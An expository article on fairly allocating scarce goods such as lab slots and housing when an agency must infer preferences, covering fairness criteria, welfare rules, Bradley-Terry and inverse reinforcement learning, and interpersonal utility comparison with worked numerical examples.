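# Fairly allocating scarce resources when preferences are inferred

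## What must an agency know to divide scarce things fairly?

Fair division is the part of economics and mathematics that deals with sharing scarce things among people who want different things. It covers problems such as allocating course places, public housing, donated food and hours on a laboratory machine. Most of the theory starts from known preferences, but a housing office or a hospital usually doesn't know what people want. It can ask them, or it can estimate their preferences from earlier choices, comparisons between options, or text they have written. A preference estimated this way is an *inferred preference*, and the fitted function that predicts how much somebody would value any possible share is a *preference model*.

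*Learning Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items from Limited Feedback* (Liu, Kempe and Micha, 2026) gives the example of several research groups that share a laboratory or a set of robots over a week. Suppose there are 21 slots, three a day. One group needs long unbroken runs, another can work only when a certain technician is on shift, and most would rather not have the nights. The agency, the central body that holds and allocates the resource, has too few good slots for everyone and cannot observe how much any group values any set of slots. How much it must find out before publishing a timetable depends on how it defines fairness.

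### Criteria and rules

An *agent* is a person or organisation that may receive a share. An *allocation* $A = (A_1, \dots, A_n)$ gives share $A_i$ to each agent $i$, and $G$ is everything there is to divide. *Utility*, written $u_i(S)$, is a number that represents how much agent $i$ prefers the share $S$ to other shares. *Ordinal* information about preferences gives only the order of the options, while *cardinal* information also includes how much more one option is preferred to another. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, warns that cardinal numbers may contain more detail than people's preferences do. Someone may know that they like chocolate more than strawberries and strawberries more than potatoes, without knowing how many times more they like one than another.

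An allocation $A$ is *Pareto efficient* if no other feasible allocation makes some agent better off and nobody worse off. In symbols, no feasible $B$ has $u_i(B_i) \ge u_i(A_i)$ for every $i$ and a strict inequality for at least one. This tests only for waste, so giving everything to one person who always wants more is Pareto efficient.

Fairness needs other tests. An allocation is *envy-free* if no agent prefers another agent's share to its own:

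$$u_i(A_i) \ge u_i(A_j) \quad \text{for all } i, j.$$

It is *proportional* if each agent gets at least one $n$th of what it thinks the whole is worth:

$$u_i(A_i) \ge u_i(G)/n \quad \text{for all } i.$$

If utilities are *additive*, meaning that a share is worth the sum of its parts, and the agency hands out everything, then every envy-free allocation is also proportional. The converse holds for two agents but can fail for three. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*, a survey by Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues (2022), gives an example in which one of three agents values all the goods together at 30 and receives a good worth 10 to her. Her share is proportional because it is exactly a third of the total, but she envies another agent, whose two goods are together worth 12 to her.

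When two families want one flat, no allocation of the flat can pass either test. Researchers therefore use a weaker one for things that do not divide. An allocation is *EF1*, envy-free up to one item, if any envy vanishes once one item comes out of the envied share:

$$u_i(A_i) \ge u_i(A_j \setminus \{g\}) \quad \text{for some item } g \text{ in } A_j.$$

The allowance can be a large one. As Amanatidis and colleagues point out, the item in question may be a house.

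These criteria sort allocations into acceptable and unacceptable ones and often leave many standing. A rule picks one. The *sum rule*, which economists call utilitarian, chooses the allocation with the highest total utility; the *maximin rule* chooses the one in which the worst-off agent's utility is highest; and the *Nash rule* chooses the one with the highest product of utilities:

$$\text{sum: } \max_A \sum_i u_i(A_i) \qquad \text{maximin: } \max_A \min_i u_i(A_i) \qquad \text{Nash: } \max_A \prod_i u_i(A_i)$$

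The sum rule ranks allocations by total utility, so in an example from Endriss it ranks utilities of 101 and 0 above utilities of 50 and 50. It also ranks 4 and 4 level with 2 and 6, because both add up to 8. The Nash rule multiplies the utilities instead, which puts 4 and 4 ahead, with a product of 16 against 12. When two allocations are equally even, it still ranks the one with the larger total higher.

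### Ana and Ben

Ana and Ben have two goods to share, X and Y, such as hours on two machines. Each good can be split into fractions of any size. Ana values all of X at 8 and all of Y at 2, while Ben values X at 6 and Y at 4. Utilities are additive, and half of a good is worth half as much as the whole. Ana and Ben each value both goods together at 10, so a proportional share is worth 5.

Under the sum rule, each good goes to whoever has the higher utility for it. Ana gets X (8 against 6) and Ben gets Y (4 against 2). Their utilities are 8 and 4, a total of 12. Ben values Ana's share at 6 and his own at 4, so he envies her. He also gets less than a proportional share.

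The other two rules first require working out which allocations are efficient. Ana would trade all of Y for anything more than a quarter of X, and Ben would trade up to two thirds of X for all of Y. So if Ana held some Y and Ben held some X, a swap could make both better off, and the allocation would not be efficient. Starting from X for Ana and Y for Ben, the only efficient way to help Ben is therefore to give him some of X. If Ana keeps a fraction $x$ of X, her utility is $8x$ and Ben's is $6(1-x) + 4 = 10 - 6x$.

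The Nash rule maximises the product $8x(10 - 6x) = 80x - 48x^2$, whose slope, $80 - 96x$, is zero at $x = 5/6$. Ana keeps five sixths of X, which she values at 6.67, and Ben gets the rest of X and all of Y, which he values at 5. He also values Ana's share at 5, so he no longer envies her. Ana doesn't envy Ben either, because she values his share at 3.33.

A larger $x$ helps Ana and hurts Ben, so the maximin rule, which maximizes the smaller of the two utilities, makes them equal. Setting $8x = 10 - 6x$ gives $x = 5/7$ and a utility of 5.71 each. Each values the other's share at 4.29, so neither envies the other.

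| | Ana's share | Ben's share | Utilities (Ana, Ben) | Total | Envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | all of X | all of Y | 8, 4 | 12 | Ben envies Ana |
| Nash rule | 5/6 of X | 1/6 of X, all of Y | 6.67, 5 | 11.67 | none |
| Maximin rule | 5/7 of X | 2/7 of X, all of Y | 5.71, 5.71 | 11.43 | none |
| Equal split | half of each | half of each | 5, 5 | 10 | none |

An agency that knows nothing about people's preferences can still use the equal split in the last row. This split is fair by both tests but wasteful, because the Nash allocation gives Ana 1.67 more and leaves Ben no worse off.

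It also gives Ben nothing extra, which some will find hard to accept. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2016) treats the equal split as a default that every participant can claim. The Nash rule never leaves anyone below that default, but it can leave someone exactly at it. The smallest version of the paper's starkest example has two goods and three agents. One agent wants only the first good, another wants only the second, and the third likes both equally. Under the Nash rule, the flexible agent gets a third of each good, no better than the equal split, while the other two each get two thirds of the only good they want. The maximin rule would give the flexible agent half of each good. Bogomolnaia and colleagues think that is too generous because it is more than an equal share of both goods.

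They also rely on an older result that, for divisible goods, the Nash rule gives people what they would buy with equal budgets. This is why economists find the rule attractive for such goods. Suppose Ana and Ben have one unit of money each, X costs 1.2 and Y costs 0.8. Ana gets the most for her money from X, so she buys five sixths of it. Ben gets the same value per unit of money from either good. He buys Y and spends his other 0.2 on the remaining sixth of X.

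If X and Y were indivisible, all three rules would give X to Ana and Y to Ben. Ben would envy Ana, but removing X from her share would end his envy, so the allocation is EF1.

### What each rule requires

Ana and Ben both prefer X to Y. An agency that knew only this ranking could not tell them apart, and an equal split would be the only allocation it could be sure would leave neither envying the other. Either of them might care almost exclusively about X, so giving one of them more than half of it could make the other envious. With X split equally, whoever got less of Y would envy the other. Ana's extra 1.67 in this example therefore depends entirely on the agency knowing more than how each person ranks the goods.

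Endriss correctly notes that the definitions of Pareto efficiency and envy-freeness use only ordinal information. However, each agent must rank whole shares, and a ranking of every mixture of X and Y already reveals the rate at which the agent would trade one for the other. Proportionality can also be checked ordinally when goods are divisible and utilities are additive, although it looks cardinal because it refers to a fraction of a total. It is enough to ask each agent whether their share is at least as good as an $n$th of everything.

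A ranking alone is more useful when items are indivisible. In Round-Robin, agents take turns picking their favourite remaining item. The agency needs to know only each agent's top remaining item at each turn, and the result is always EF1 if utilities are additive. An agent who picks before another in every round has no reason to envy them. The later agent would not envy the earlier one if the earlier agent's first item were removed, because each of the later agent's picks comes before the earlier agent's next one. An agency could run Round-Robin on inferred rankings without estimating how strong anyone's preferences are.

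The three welfare rules need cardinal utilities, and they depend on different features of those numbers. Doubling both of Ben's utilities, to 12 and 8, doesn't change his choices, because he would still trade X for Y at the same rate. But the sum rule now gives him everything. The maximin rule gives Ana all of X and Ben all of Y, for a utility of 8 each, which is the allocation that originally left Ben envious under the sum rule. The Nash rule still gives Ana five sixths of X, because doubling Ben's utility doubles the product for every allocation.

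An agency that applies the sum rule must know how much each person gains, measured in a unit common to all of them. To apply the maximin rule, it must know who is worse off. Both rules require interpersonal comparisons, and whether anything could justify these is an old dispute. The Nash rule doesn't need a common unit, but it does need a meaningful zero for each person's utility. Suppose the agency adds 2 to Ben's utility under every allocation, to count something he already owns. The sum rule's choice doesn't change, but the Nash rule now gives Ana all of X.

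Celine, Suksompong and Teh (2026) prove in *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* that, among rules that maximise a continuous, increasing function of the agents' utilities, only the Nash rule guarantees EF1 whenever it is possible to give everyone something of value. The same holds if the allowance is any fixed number of items $k$ instead of one. Their proof uses identical goods. Suppose there are 100 identical vouchers, each worth 2 on Ana's scale and 1 on Ben's. The Nash rule gives them 50 each, the sum rule gives Ana all 100, and the maximin rule gives her about a third. The gaps under the sum and maximin rules widen as the number of vouchers grows, so no fixed allowance can cover them. Because the Nash rule is indifferent to scale, an agency that can estimate each person's trade-offs can use it without a common scale.

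### Leaving the division to the parties

The founders of the subject thought instead that the agency needed to know nothing, because the parties should divide things for themselves, as only they know their own values. In his introduction to Barbanel's *The Geometry of Efficient Fair Division*, the mathematician Alan Taylor traces the mathematical work to Hugo Steinhaus, Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster in the 1940s. They wanted to extend divide-and-choose, in which one person cuts and the other picks, to larger groups. Their procedures give every participant a strategy that secures a proportional share by that participant's own measure, even if all the others conspire. Envy-freeness entered the subject with a question that George Gamow and Marvin Stern posed in 1959.

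Divide-and-choose can work very well for Ana and Ben. If Ben cuts, he might put five sixths of X in one pile and everything else in the other, making both piles worth 5 to him. Ana then takes the pile of X, which gives them the Nash allocation without an agency or any written numbers. If Ana cuts instead, she might put five eighths of X in one pile and everything else in the other. Ben would take the second pile, worth 6.25 to him, and she would have 5. But either of them could just as safely cut both goods in half, which would produce the wasteful equal split, so the procedure protects each party but doesn't guarantee efficiency.

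Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, made the broader argument that no planner has all the knowledge needed to allocate a whole economy's resources, because that knowledge is scattered among individuals. If a planner did have all the relevant information and "a given system of preferences", he wrote, the answer would be "simple enough". His remedy was the price system, which limits how far his argument applies here, because these agencies often allocate things, such as kidneys and school places, that the law or public opinion keeps off the market.

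In some systems between the two positions, the parties supply the values and the agency does the arithmetic. NYU's *Adjusted Winner* website presents a procedure by Steven Brams and Alan Taylor in which two people in a dispute state how much each good matters to them and an algorithm divides the goods. Spliddit, a public website for problems such as dividing an inheritance, has each user distribute 1,000 points among the objects. Where direct reports like these work, an agency has little reason to guess people's preferences.

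### Why agencies infer

Direct reports stop working when there are too many possible shares. With $m$ items there are $2^m$ different bundles, so the 21 laboratory slots make 2,097,152. Spliddit avoids the problem by assuming that utilities are additive. Bogomolnaia and colleagues defend that choice because asking people how objects complement one another is potentially complex with six objects and "outright impossible" with ten or more. The simplification may do little harm for heirlooms, but for a research group that needs unbroken runs it omits the most important fact, that two adjacent slots are worth far more than two separate ones. The agency could instead use a preference model that assumes a bundle's value is the sum of its slots' values plus a bonus for each adjacent pair. It would then need to estimate only 41 numbers per group, 21 for slots and 20 for pairs, and a modest record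 of past bookings might be enough. The accuracy of the predictions for the other two million bundles would depend on that assumption.

People may also have no settled answer to give. A group that has never used the new microscope cannot say what a night on it is worth, and a family may know little about a district where it has never lived. Liu and colleagues design their method for an agency that starts with no information about values. The agency proposes a complete timetable, the groups use it for a week, somebody reports a violation of fairness, and the agency revises the timetable. An agency with records of similar groups could predict a group's values before the first week, but that group might differ from the others. Even people who know what they want make mistakes when they fill in the forms, which is another reason to consult a model.

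Some people cannot report their preferences at all, such as unconscious patients, infants, and people with advanced dementia. Divide-and-choose does not work when one party can neither cut nor choose. Relatives may speak for a patient, but they are usually inferring too, from how the patient lived and what the patient once said. An agency that declines to infer preferences can still divide the resource equally or hold a lottery, if it accepts the resulting waste.

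## How are preferences inferred from what people do and say?

An agency can fit preference models for the laboratory's research groups using several kinds of evidence. It can ask a group which of two timetables it prefers, which gives a *pairwise comparison*. It can look up which slot the group booked when several were free. The booking log also records longer courses of action, such as taking a slot on Tuesday to calibrate a machine for Wednesday, and the groups may have written applications explaining what they need. None of these records contains a utility, so the agency has to assume how utilities lead to choices and then look for the utilities that make the recorded choices most likely.

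### The Bradley–Terry model

For pairwise comparisons the usual assumption is the *Bradley–Terry model*. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo, which Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. An agent chooses X over Y with probability

$$P(X \text{ over } Y) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(u_X-u_Y)/s\right)}.$$

Here $s$ is the size of the *choice noise*, the random part of an agent's choices that sometimes leads the agent to pick the option it values less. If the two utilities are equal, the agent picks each option with probability one half. The probability of picking the option with higher utility approaches one as the difference in utility grows relative to $s$.

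The formula follows if the agent adds an independent random draw from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) to each option's utility and picks the option with the larger sum. With more than two options, the same procedure gives the *multinomial logit* model, in which the chance of choosing option $j$ is $\exp(u_j/s)$ divided by the sum of this expression over all the options.

Economists usually treat the random numbers as reasons that the agent knows and the observer doesn't (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). On this reading, an agent who picks the usually worse option is right to do so that day. Other researchers treat the random numbers as errors. Both readings lead to the same formula, but the first gives an agency a reason to let people choose for themselves on the day, while the second gives it a reason to correct their choices.

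Take Ben, who values X at 6 and Y at 4. The agency doesn't know these numbers, but it has offered him X or Y 100 times and he took X 88 times. If his chance of taking X is $p$, the probability of this record is proportional to

$$p^{88}(1-p)^{12}.$$

*Maximum likelihood* fitting chooses the value that makes the record most probable. The slope of the logarithm is zero where $88/p = 12/(1-p)$, so $p = 0.88$. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

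$$\frac{u_X-u_Y}{s} = \ln\frac{0.88}{0.12} \approx 1.99.$$

With $s$ set to 1, the estimated utility difference is about 2, which is correct. With only a hundred choices, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 2.6.

The Nash rule needs a zero point as well as the difference between utilities. Utilities of 6 and 4 fit Ben's record as well as 102 and 100. To find the zero point, the agency could offer him a choice between all of Y and some fraction of X. Suppose he chooses each about half the time when the fraction is two thirds. If utilities are additive and receiving nothing has a utility of zero, Y is then worth two thirds as much as X. Together with a difference of 2, this gives utilities of 6 and 4. The scale still depends on having set $s$ to 1. If $s$ were really 2, both utilities would double, which matters for the sum rule but not for the Nash rule.

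The agency can estimate how strong Ben's preference is only because he sometimes takes Y. Ana values X at 8 and Y at 2, so with the same noise she takes X 99.75% of the time, and the chance that she never takes Y in 100 offers is 78%. If she never does, the likelihood keeps rising as the estimated difference grows, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. Fang and colleagues describe the standard remedy, which is to add a *prior*, an assumption about how large such differences usually are. A prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 gives Ana an estimated difference of about 4.5, and one with a standard deviation of 10 gives about 7.2. The true difference is 6. When someone's preference is very clear, its estimated strength therefore depends largely on the agency's assumption.

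Some patterns of choice don't fit any set of utilities. For example, a group might usually prefer Monday to Wednesday, Wednesday to Friday, and Friday to Monday. The 21 laboratory slots make 210 pairs, each with its own choice probability, but the Bradley–Terry model has only 20 free parameters to fit them. The logit model also assumes that adding an option never changes the relative popularity of the others. Suppose applicants split evenly between a flat in the north and one in the south, and the agency then lists an identical second flat in the south. The model predicts that a third will choose each flat, but about half would probably still choose the one in the north.

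### Features and similar people

Few agencies have 100 choices from anyone, and none has a choice for every possible share, so they estimate the value of a share's features. A slot's utility might be a weighted sum, with one weight for being at night, another for having the technician on shift, and another for being next to a slot the group already holds. With these weights, the agency can predict the value of a slot that nobody has booked.

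A model can predict people's choices well and still have the wrong weights. Suppose the technician works only by day. Every recorded choice between a day slot and a night slot is then also a choice between having the technician and not having her. The agency can predict that a group will choose the day, but it can't tell whether the group wants daylight or the technician, which matters if it considers moving her to nights. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, prove a more general gap between predicting choices and recovering weights. If people answer without noise, the number of comparisons needed to predict their other answers grows only in proportion to the number of features. Recovering the weights can be infeasible even with perfect answers if the agency can't choose the comparisons, but it is feasible, with or without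 noise, if the agency can. They also cite a more hopeful result for Bradley–Terry choices, which requires the recorded options to vary enough in every direction. An allocating agency should care more about the weights than about the predictions, because it will propose shares unlike those in its records.

Features of the agents also help. Suppose a new user has chosen between X and Y four times and taken X three times. These choices give a difference of 1.1, with an interval from about −1.2 to 3.4, which is nearly useless. If similar users have differences that average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the agency can weight the two sources by their precision, which gives about 1.9. Statisticians call this borrowing strength. The user's own choices account for only about a sixth of the result, so the estimate for somebody with unusual tastes and a short record will be close to the average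 for similar users.

Pooling data from several years may be unavoidable in practice. *Discrete Choice under Congestion* (2026), which fits a logit model to choices of college subjects, pools years because the preference estimates need the extra variation between subjects. It then uses each year's actual capacities and offer rates to work out what a different policy would do.

People may also differ in how noisily they choose. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let the noise depend on a person's characteristics while everyone shares one utility function. They show that noise and utility can be distinguished only if part of the noise formula is fixed in advance. Their model is suited to judging the quality of written answers from raters with varying expertise. It would be a poor choice for a laboratory,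 because a group that prefers nights would look like a careless group that prefers days.

The same methods can be applied to written applications. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) describes how to have a language model compare texts in pairs, for instance by how negative two advertisements are, and then use Bradley–Terry to place all the texts on one scale. The method corrects for the models' tendency to favour an answer because of its position. An agency could use it to rank application letters by how urgently they ask for daytime slots. But the scale would measure how urgent the letters sound, so a forceful writer would score above a plain one with the same need. It seems safer to use the text to decide which features belong in the preference model. An agency may learn more from a sentence such as "we cannot run the machine without the technician", which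 suggests including the technician's availability, than from dozens of recorded bookings.

### Choices under constraints

An applicant for housing may choose a flat they like less because its queue is shorter. Suppose flat A is worth 2 more than flat B to a certain kind of applicant, and each year of waiting reduces a flat's value to them by 1. If the wait for A is four years longer, A is worse by 2 overall, and with $s = 1$ only 12% of these applicants will choose it. A model that leaves out the queue will reverse their true preference, estimating that B is worth 2 more to them than A.

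To include the queue, the agency has to estimate the value of the flats and the effect of waiting together, and it can't separate the two if the difference in queue length never changes. If A's queue is always four years longer, the same choices could mean that A is better by 2 and each year of waiting lowers a flat's value by 1, that the flats are equally good and each year lowers it by 0.5, or that A is better by 6 and each year lowers it by 2. The agency could tell which is right from a period when the queues were equal. If 88% of the same kind of applicant chose A then, A is better by 2 and each year of waiting lowers a flat's value by 1.

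*Passenger Path Choice Estimation Using Smart Card Data* (2023) uses the times when passengers tap in and out to estimate how they choose routes through Hong Kong's crowded rail network. Ignoring that full trains leave some people on the platform can bias the estimated preferences. If a passenger has to wait for a second train, a model that assumes there is always room could wrongly attribute the delay to a longer route.

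Sometimes the agency doesn't know what the options were. A family may have chosen a flat from a list of ten after looking at only four, or after the best one had gone. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) points out that we then can't infer that the family preferred its chosen flat to every other flat on the list, because it may not have considered them all. The paper's method assumes only that each person considered at least some minimum number of options. If the family looked at no fewer than four flats, the chosen one must be better for them than at least three others. This conclusion is weak, but it doesn't require guessing which flats they saw.

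A wrong guess about what someone could have chosen does more harm in some cases than in others. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines a robot that learns from a person's choices but is mistaken about which options the person had. Under certain conditions the mistake does no harm on average. The worst inferences occur when the robot wrongly believes the best option was available and also doesn't know about some of the options the person did have. A housing agency would make this kind of mistake if it thought a family had turned down an excellent flat that was already taken, and didn't know about the private rentals the family was considering.

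Inferring preferences is harder in school choice, because families choose what to put on an application form that affects where their children go. Che, Grenet and He (2025), in *Allocating Students to Schools*, call inferring true preferences from such forms a central challenge of empirical work on school choice. Before New York City redesigned its high school admissions in 2004, students could apply to at most five of more than 600 programmes, so a student with no realistic chance at a favourite programme had good reason to leave it out.

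Che and colleagues review several ways to interpret the forms. The simplest is to treat each list as a true ranking, but then a favourite that a family left out because admission seemed hopeless looks like a school they don't want. Another is to treat the whole application as a choice between lotteries. This can explain why the family left out their favourite, but only if the researcher knows what families believed about their chances. Researchers can also ignore the lists and use the final assignments, if these are *stable*, which implies that each student got their favourite among the schools that would have admitted them. They then apply the logit model to only those schools. This approach needs no theory of how families fill in forms, but it doesn't show how students feel about schools that wouldn't have admitted them.

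### Courses of action

A group that books a slot on Tuesday to calibrate a machine may get nothing from Tuesday itself. To interpret a series of actions like this, the agency needs a model of planning. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a *reward function*, which gives a number for each action in each situation, from a course of action. Rawat and Rust show that it closely matches a method that economists developed separately, called dynamic discrete choice. In both, the value of action $a$ in situation $z$ is

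$$Q(z,a) = r(z,a) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[V(z')],$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $V(z')$ is the value of carrying on from the next situation $z'$, and $\beta$ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. The chance of each action follows the logit formula, with $Q$ in place of utility. A typical fitting procedure starts from a trial reward function, works out the plans it implies, calculates how probable they make the recorded actions, and adjusts the reward function until that probability is as high as possible.

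The method works on a large scale. Google Maps researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and Rawat and Rust report that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. They also describe a Danish study that is closer to what an agency needs. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little to show directly what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated people's preferences for cars from their behaviour under the high tax, then simulated other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most people better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon emissions.

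Such simulations rely on having the right reward function, and many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Imagine that the laboratory has always let the calibration slot and the following slot as a pair, and that a group values the pair at 10. The group may get 0 from calibrating and 10 from the experiment, or 5 from each. Its bookings would be the same. If the agency now gives the second slot to someone else, the calibration slot is worthless on the first account and worth 5 on the second. More generally, if $r$ fits the record, then so does

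$$r'(z,a) = r(z,a) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[h(z')] - h(z)$$

for any function $h$ of the situation. The extra terms move reward between steps without changing which plan is best, as long as actions keep leading to the same situations.

Economists often get around this by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every situation, such as doing nothing. Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is "far from innocuous", because a model that gets it wrong can fit past behavior perfectly and still predict the wrong response to a change. Agencies are particularly exposed to this error because a new allocation changes the environment. A better approach is to observe the same person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences, which can determine the rewards up to a constant.

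Inferring preferences from comparisons of whole courses of action still requires assumptions. Most earlier work assumed that people compare short clips of behaviour by adding up the rewards in each. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) challenges this with two clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a wall, and in the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The first contains more reward because the car hasn't crashed yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second. The paper proposes that people instead judge how far each clip departs from the best possible decisions. In a simple delivery game, this assumption predicted people's comparisons better and led to better behaviour when an algorithm acted on the inferred rewards.

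### Goals and mistakes

All the methods so far assume that people usually choose what is better for them, but behaviour can't confirm this. Ben's 88 choices of X fit a man who prefers X by 2 and usually chooses what he prefers just as well as a man who prefers Y by 2 and usually chooses wrongly. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the second man has $u_X - u_Y = -2$ and $s = -1$, and the minus signs cancel. The agency excludes him by requiring $s$ to be positive.

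In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Even someone who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation therefore cannot infer anything about what the person wants without assuming something about the planner.

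Armstrong and Mindermann find that favoring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't help to identify their preferences. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the person wants nothing and acts as they do regardless, or that their only goal at each moment is to do whatever they in fact do. A realistic account, with human goals and biases, is more complicated than either. Reversing both the goals and the planner of the realistic account gives a person who wants the opposite and always fails, and this takes only a slightly longer program. The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the right answer is short, but that would amount to putting the answer in beforehand.

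Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" that observation alone can't supply, though they accept that people largely agree about when others are being irrational. No housing officer will conclude that applicants want the worst flats, for example, but less extreme cases are harder. A family that keeps turning down flats on the edge of town may dislike living there, or may overestimate the journey to work. A group that always books at the last minute may value flexibility, or may put things off. The agency should allocate according to the behaviour if it reflects a preference, but may serve people better by departing from it if it reflects a misjudgement or procrastination.

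Outside knowledge can narrow the possibilities. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players. Researchers could safely assume that the players wanted to win, so they could infer what servers believed about how their choice of serve affected their chances. The agency is usually trying to learn the goal, so it has to assume something about beliefs and planning instead. It may be able to test a specific suspicion, for example by giving the family accurate journey times and seeing whether it still refuses. Asking the family also helps, but only if the agency assumes that the answers are honest and well informed.

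### Concern for others

When agents share a resource, their choices may reflect what they want for one another. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model this by adding a weighted average of the other agents' rewards to each agent's own. In a group of $n$, agent $i$ acts on

$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \ne i} r_k.$$

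An agent with $\lambda_i = 0$ is selfish, one with $\lambda_i = 1$ gives the average reward of the others the same weight as its own, and one with a negative weight is willing to give up some of its own reward to reduce theirs.

If Ben chooses one of the two goods and Ana gets the other, taking X gives him 6 and her 2, while taking Y gives him 4 and her 8. With a weight of $\lambda$ on her reward, X is better for him by $2 - 6\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the difference is −1, and with $s = 1$ he takes X only 27% of the time. An agency that ignored his concern for Ana would conclude that he prefers Y and might keep giving him Y even when nobody else needed X.

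The agency can find out by pairing Ben with someone else. If the other person values both goods at 5, Ben's choice makes no difference to them, and he takes X 88% of the time. His own preference for X is therefore 2, and comparing this with his choices when paired with Ana gives a weight of 0.5 on her reward. This calculation assumes that the other people's values are known. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that everyone's own rewards can be recovered, up to a constant, if each agent appears in two groups where its actions have sufficiently different consequences. Not knowing the weights in advance adds no further ambiguity under the same conditions.

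In one test of the idea on simulated agents, three artificial cooks with weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 worked in pairs to prepare and deliver soup in a shared kitchen. The estimated weights converged on the true ones as the number of recordings grew, and the estimated rewards became accurate after more than 100 recordings of 1,000 steps each. With only two cooks, who always worked together, the estimated weights were worse than random guesses even after many recordings.

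Preferences may be harder to infer in real groups than among the cooks. The model assumes that agents know one another's rewards and care equally about everyone else, but a research group might give up a slot for a collaborator and not for a rival. An earlier version of the paper called the weight a "fairness" level, which could mislead an agency that wants to learn people's views on fair division. The model has no term for a dislike of inequality, and in a pair, an agent with a weight of 1 cares only about the total reward, which is what the sum rule maximizes.

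## Can the inferred utilities of different people be compared?

An agency that uses the sum rule adds Ana's utility to Ben's. The total means something only if one unit on Ana's scale stands for as much as one unit on Ben's, and no record of their choices can establish that. If the utilities $u_i$ fit everything agent $i$ has ever chosen, then so do

$$u_i' = a_i u_i + b_i$$

for any positive $a_i$ and any $b_i$, as long as the agency also multiplies the assumed choice noise by $a_i$. The number $a_i$ changes the unit and $b_i$ moves the zero, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

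### Changing one person's scale

Doubling Ben's utilities was one such change. More generally, suppose the agency multiplies them by $k$, so that he values X at $6k$ and Y at $4k$, while Ana still values them at 8 and 2. The sum rule gives Ben X if $6k$ is more than 8, and Y if $4k$ is more than 2. Ana therefore gets everything if $k$ is below 1/2, Ben gets everything if $k$ is above 4/3, and in between Ana gets X and Ben gets Y.

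Under the maximin rule, Ana keeps the fraction $x$ of X that makes the two utilities equal. Setting $8x = k(10-6x)$ gives $x = 10k/(8+6k)$, for any $k$ up to 2. The Nash rule gives her 5/6 of X whatever $k$ is.

| Ben's utilities for X and Y | Ana's share, sum rule | Ana's share, maximin rule | Ana's share, Nash rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1.33 ($k=1/3$) | everything | 1/3 of X | 5/6 of X |
| 6 and 4 ($k=1$) | all of X | 5/7 of X | 5/6 of X |
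| 12 and 8 ($k=2$) | nothing | all of X | 5/6 of X |

Larger inferred utilities help Ben under the sum rule, because he seems to gain more from each good, but hurt him under the maximin rule, because he seems better off already.

Shifting the zero point of Ben's utility scale doesn't change the sum rule's allocation, but it does change the Nash and maximin allocations. If the agency adds $b$ to his utility under every allocation, for any $b$ from 0 to 2, the Nash rule gives Ana $(10+b)/12$ of X and the maximin rule gives her $(10+b)/14$.

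The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* classifies assumptions about comparability by which changes of scale should not affect the result. The table below applies this classification to the criteria and rules for dividing goods.

| What the agency must know | Changes of scale that make no difference | What it can then use |
|---|---|---|
| Order only: how each person ranks whole shares | any increasing function, a different one for each person | Pareto efficiency, envy-freeness, EF1 |
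| A zero point: each person's trade-offs, and what counts as zero for that person | $a_i u_i$ | Nash rule; proportionality for indivisible goods |
| A common unit: how one person's gain compares with another's | $a u_i + b_i$, with the same $a$ for everyone | sum rule |
| A common level: who is better off than whom | any increasing function, the same one for everyone | maximin rule |

Some simple rules need very little information about how people's utilities compare. For example, a housing agency could minimise the number of families who fall below a line that marks an acceptable home. It would need to know only which side of the line each family is on, though the line would have to mean the same thing for every family.

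Roberts (2006) explains in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that the kinds of comparison available also limit which rules can be used. Suppose a rule must rank the options whatever people's utilities are, respect unanimous preferences, compare any two options without regard to a third, and treat everyone alike. If only gains and losses are comparable, only the sum rule meets these conditions. If only levels are comparable, the rule must judge each option by the utility of the person at one position in the order from worst off to best off, and a mild requirement of equity makes that the worst-off person. If nothing is comparable, no rule meets the conditions, even if the agency knows how strong each person's preferences are relative to that person's other preferences. This last result extends Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem.

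Even if an agency can compare both gains and levels of utility between people, it is limited in how it can weigh inequality. Roberts gives the example of an agency that considers utilities of 10 and 10 as good as 8 and 14. If the size of the unit is arbitrary, the agency must also consider 10 and 10 as good as 9 and 12 or 6 and 18, so it cannot become more averse to inequality as the gap widens.

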